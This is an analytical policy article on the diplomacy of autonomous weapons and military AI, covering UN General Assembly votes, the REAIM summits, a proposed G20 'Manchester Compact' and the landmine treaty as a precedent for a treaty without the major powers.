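British voters appear to prefer a treaty on AI weapons. In a survey published in October, 94 per cent of British respondents supported one, and results in France and Germany were similar. But the survey came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, and few people will tell a pollster that they oppose controlling AI weapons.

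Canada has moved the other way. In 2019 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau instructed his foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. Three years later Canada instead backed the principles and good practices that South Korea and four other countries were proposing in Geneva. Canada's absence from the seven is notable because its diplomats created the landmine treaty in the 1990s by leaving talks like these.

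### How South Korea, Australia, Turkey and Israel voted

The United Nations publishes which states voted against a General Assembly resolution and which abstained. Its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists these states for two relevant resolutions, one on autonomous weapons and the other, sponsored by South Korea and the Netherlands, on military AI in general.

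| Resolution (for–against–abstaining) | South Korea | Australia | Turkey | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 (166–3–15) | Almost certainly for | Almost certainly for | Abstained | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 (164–6–7) | Almost certainly for | Almost certainly for | Abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, committee, October 2026 (163–5–9) | Not against | Not against | Not against | Against |
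| Military AI, December 2025 (167–5–5) | Sponsor | Almost certainly for | Almost certainly for | Against |

"Almost certainly for" means that the country was on neither list and that few of the 193 members missed the vote (nine in 2024 and 16 in 2025).

South Korea and Australia have shifted the most. In 2018 campaigners counted them with Israel, Russia and the United States as the main opponents of treaty talks. They now seem to vote with the majority, but have done little more. Neither was among the 31 countries that sponsored the 2025 resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and neither joined the seven in Geneva.

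Turkey also abstained in the first committee vote, in 2023, as Computer Weekly reported. Turkish diplomats have argued that states should agree on a definition before they agree on a ban. A ban on machines that choose their own targets would affect Turkey less than its abstentions suggest, because a person chooses the targets of its best-selling drones, the TB2 and the Akinci. The ban would affect the Kargu if a buyer could switch off the requirement for an operator's approval.

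Israel moved from abstaining on the resolution to voting against it in 2025. The United States also voted against it that year, after opposing a negotiating mandate in 2024 without voting against the resolution. Israel may have followed its ally, or it may have seen a chance to vote no with less embarrassment. It has argued for years that autonomous weapons might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Its army makes a similar claim about its targeting software, and outsiders cannot check either claim.

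The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons was also milder than the 2024 one. In 2024 the Assembly created a separate round of talks in New York, but in 2025 it only encouraged further exchanges and sent the matter back to the CCW. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine abstained in 2024 but not in 2025. India voted against the 2023 text in committee, abstained in 2024, and neither voted against nor abstained in 2025. Some of these governments may have changed their minds, but it is at least as likely that they found less to object to in the milder text.

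A country can also vote against a resolution whose aim it supports. In December 2025 Britain and France voted against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. Both had promised such control in 2022, in a joint paper with the United States, so they probably voted no because they dislike other countries setting conditions on their nuclear forces.

### REAIM loses its signatures

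The REAIM summits were supposed to avoid the CCW's problem. A country that dislikes a REAIM document can leave it unsigned, and the others can go ahead.

In February 2023 about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" in The Hague. Critics pointed out that it did not deal with drones that kill without human intervention. In September 2024 a summit in Seoul produced a "blueprint for action" that included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. It received 61 endorsements, but China did not sign. In February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

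The Spanish document was still voluntary, and its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and proper testing. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between Washington and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign. If so, some of the earlier support came from a wish to align with the United States. The greater detail may also have discouraged some governments, since endorsing a principle on testing invites questions about their tests, while they can endorse "responsible use" without consulting their defence ministries.

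At that summit, Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want limits but do not want to be the only ones who accept them. A voluntary document does little to solve this, because governments cannot tell whether others are keeping to it.

South Korea endorsed all three documents, and Australia endorsed the first two. Israel attended the first summit but did not sign. In 2026 Reuters named Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine among the signatories. The list was incomplete, so the absence of Australia and Turkey does not prove that they refused.

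Some of this diplomacy has moved to the UN. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a resolution on military AI, first introduced in 2024, passed in committee in 2025 by 166 votes to 5. South Korea and the Netherlands have used the resolution to keep countries discussing the subject without American help, but the "structured dialogue" in the 2026 version does not commit any country to a limit.

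### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, nine days after the Geneva conference ended, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will preside over the G20 in 2027 and wants to use the presidency to secure what Burnham calls a "Manchester Compact". His office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

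The headings do not mention weapons, and most general agreements on AI leave them out. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for instance, does not cover national defence. If the compact follows that pattern, it will not affect the Digital Targeting Web or anything Britain does with the Pentagon.

If it does cover weapons, it will face familiar opponents. The G20 also works by consensus, and its members include the United States, Russia and China. South Korea, Turkey and Australia are members too, but Israel is not. Britain could instead gather signatures from willing countries, as the REAIM hosts do, but the list might look much like the one from A Coruña. Disclosure of incidents may be the best opening. Armies already investigate accidents with their own weapons, and promising to share some of what they learn would be a smaller concession than promising not to build a weapon.

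### Do the countries that build these weapons back binding rules?

Middle-power diplomacy mostly does not restrain the states that build autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel build such weapons, or weapons close to them, and all three oppose binding rules. China has abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution every year since 2023. Among the seven sponsors of the Geneva proposal, Brazil and Austria make military aircraft or drones, while Panama has no army. None of the seven sells arms on the scale of Israel, Turkey or South Korea.

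Some middle powers that make advanced weapons still support limits on autonomous ones. Norway makes an anti-ship missile that recognises its target from an infrared image, and in October it called for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". Pakistan builds and buys armed drones and has supported a ban for more than a decade. Its main rival, India, has more money and a larger technology industry, so India would probably lose more from a ban. In the racing models, a competitor that is behind takes risks to catch up, but Pakistan's policy suggests that such a competitor may also call for the race to end.

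Fear of a neighbour explains some of the reluctance better than the arms industry does. Six of the 15 countries that abstained in 2024 were Poland, Romania, Ukraine and the three Baltic states, all of which feel threatened by Russia. Apart from Ukraine, none was a leading maker of autonomous weapons. They had reason not to promise to do without a weapon that Russia might use against them.

The countries most willing to accept limits tend to be those with the least to give up. They can still be sincere, and some country has to go first. But New Zealand is unlikely to accelerate an arms race anyway, and its support for a ban has little effect on any battlefield.

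### Are the votes cheap?

Fewer countries support measures that would commit them to more. In the autumn of 2026, 171 countries backed a dialogue on military AI and 163 backed negotiations on some kind of instrument. In Geneva, about 100 wanted binding rules, and roughly a dozen wanted a finished draft within a year. The figures are not strictly comparable, because 193 countries can vote in the General Assembly and only 128 are parties to the CCW, but at least some governments are voting for measures in New York that they do not push for in Geneva.

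Nobody can enforce the documents either. The General Assembly's resolutions do not bind its members, and REAIM has no inspectors. No defence ministry is known to have cancelled or delayed a weapon because of a resolution or a REAIM document.

Defenders reply that diplomacy works more slowly, by supplying definitions that armies then use. This is reasonable because several of the five safeguards need agreed definitions. An official who wants to stop a customer from making a piloted drone autonomous has to write that condition into the export licence, using a definition that the customer's lawyers will accept. Weapon reviewers and allied commanders also need shared definitions. If 128 countries agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, each of them can use that definition without extra work.

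There is little evidence that diplomacy has restrained autonomous weapons so far. In 2019 the CCW parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon and that states should review new weapons when international law requires it. Australia and Britain were already carrying out such reviews, and the principles do not seem to have led Israel or Turkey to publish any. National policy may instead be influencing diplomacy, since diplomats seem to have borrowed wording that a defence ministry already accepted. Britain adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" in 2022, and drafts of the Geneva text from 2024 onwards contained the similar phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

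Borrowed wording can still be useful later. Britain chose the phrase because it was vague, but it becomes harder to interpret loosely once other countries have agreed on examples of what it rules out, and two more years of drafting might produce some. However, Russia and the United States will take part in the talks, and in November Russia reportedly objected even to the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

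### A treaty without the big powers

Countries that want binding rules can get round the veto in at least three ways.

The least dramatic option is to use the CCW itself. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks the other parties for their views. If a majority agrees, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to every country. According to Stop Killer Robots, a majority is 65 parties, and by August 66 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text.

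A margin of one vote is thin, and it is easier for a state to say it is ready to negotiate than to sign a letter that bypasses the United States and Russia. The convention also requires the conference to adopt any protocol "in the same manner" as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could argue that it still has a veto, and the majority would then face the same obstacle in a larger forum.

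The General Assembly offers a way out of that. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets conditions for exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty seven years later. The September 2026 text, however, is only a set of elements. Somebody would have to turn it into a complete treaty first, and the new mandate gives the expert group until 2028.

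Countries can also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as they did with landmines. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited other governments to return to Ottawa in little more than a year to sign a complete ban. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, did not get it, and stayed out. In December 1997, 122 countries signed.

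That treaty is the best argument for going ahead without the great powers. Russia, China, India, Israel, South Korea and the United States never joined, yet the legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared. Recorded casualties more than halved between 1999 and 2013, before new wars pushed them up again. Even the United States bought no new anti-personnel mines for many years.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to uphold than the ban on mines. Inspectors can count and destroy mines, but whether a loitering munition is autonomous may depend on one software setting, which a government could leave off in peacetime and turn on the first day of a war. Many armies had also come to regard mines as old weapons they could do without, while defence ministers do not talk about autonomous weapons that way.

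A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have a similar membership to the landmine treaty, which Australia, Britain and Turkey have joined and South Korea and Israel have not. South Korea stayed out because it has a heavily armed border close to its capital, and that reason applies at least as strongly to guns that can fire by themselves. Judging by its voting record, Turkey would hesitate to join this time. Australia and Britain have fought beside American forces that kept their landmines, and a new treaty could let them do the same with American forces that use autonomous weapons. But allied forces can use separate minefields more easily than they can use separate versions of one targeting network.

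Fear can also drive countries out of a treaty that has worked for a quarter of a century. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined it. That winter, 159 countries voted in the General Assembly to support the treaty, and only Russia voted against. Four of the five that left had abstained in a vote on autonomous weapons the year before. A ban on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would require them to give up another weapon that their neighbour is already using.
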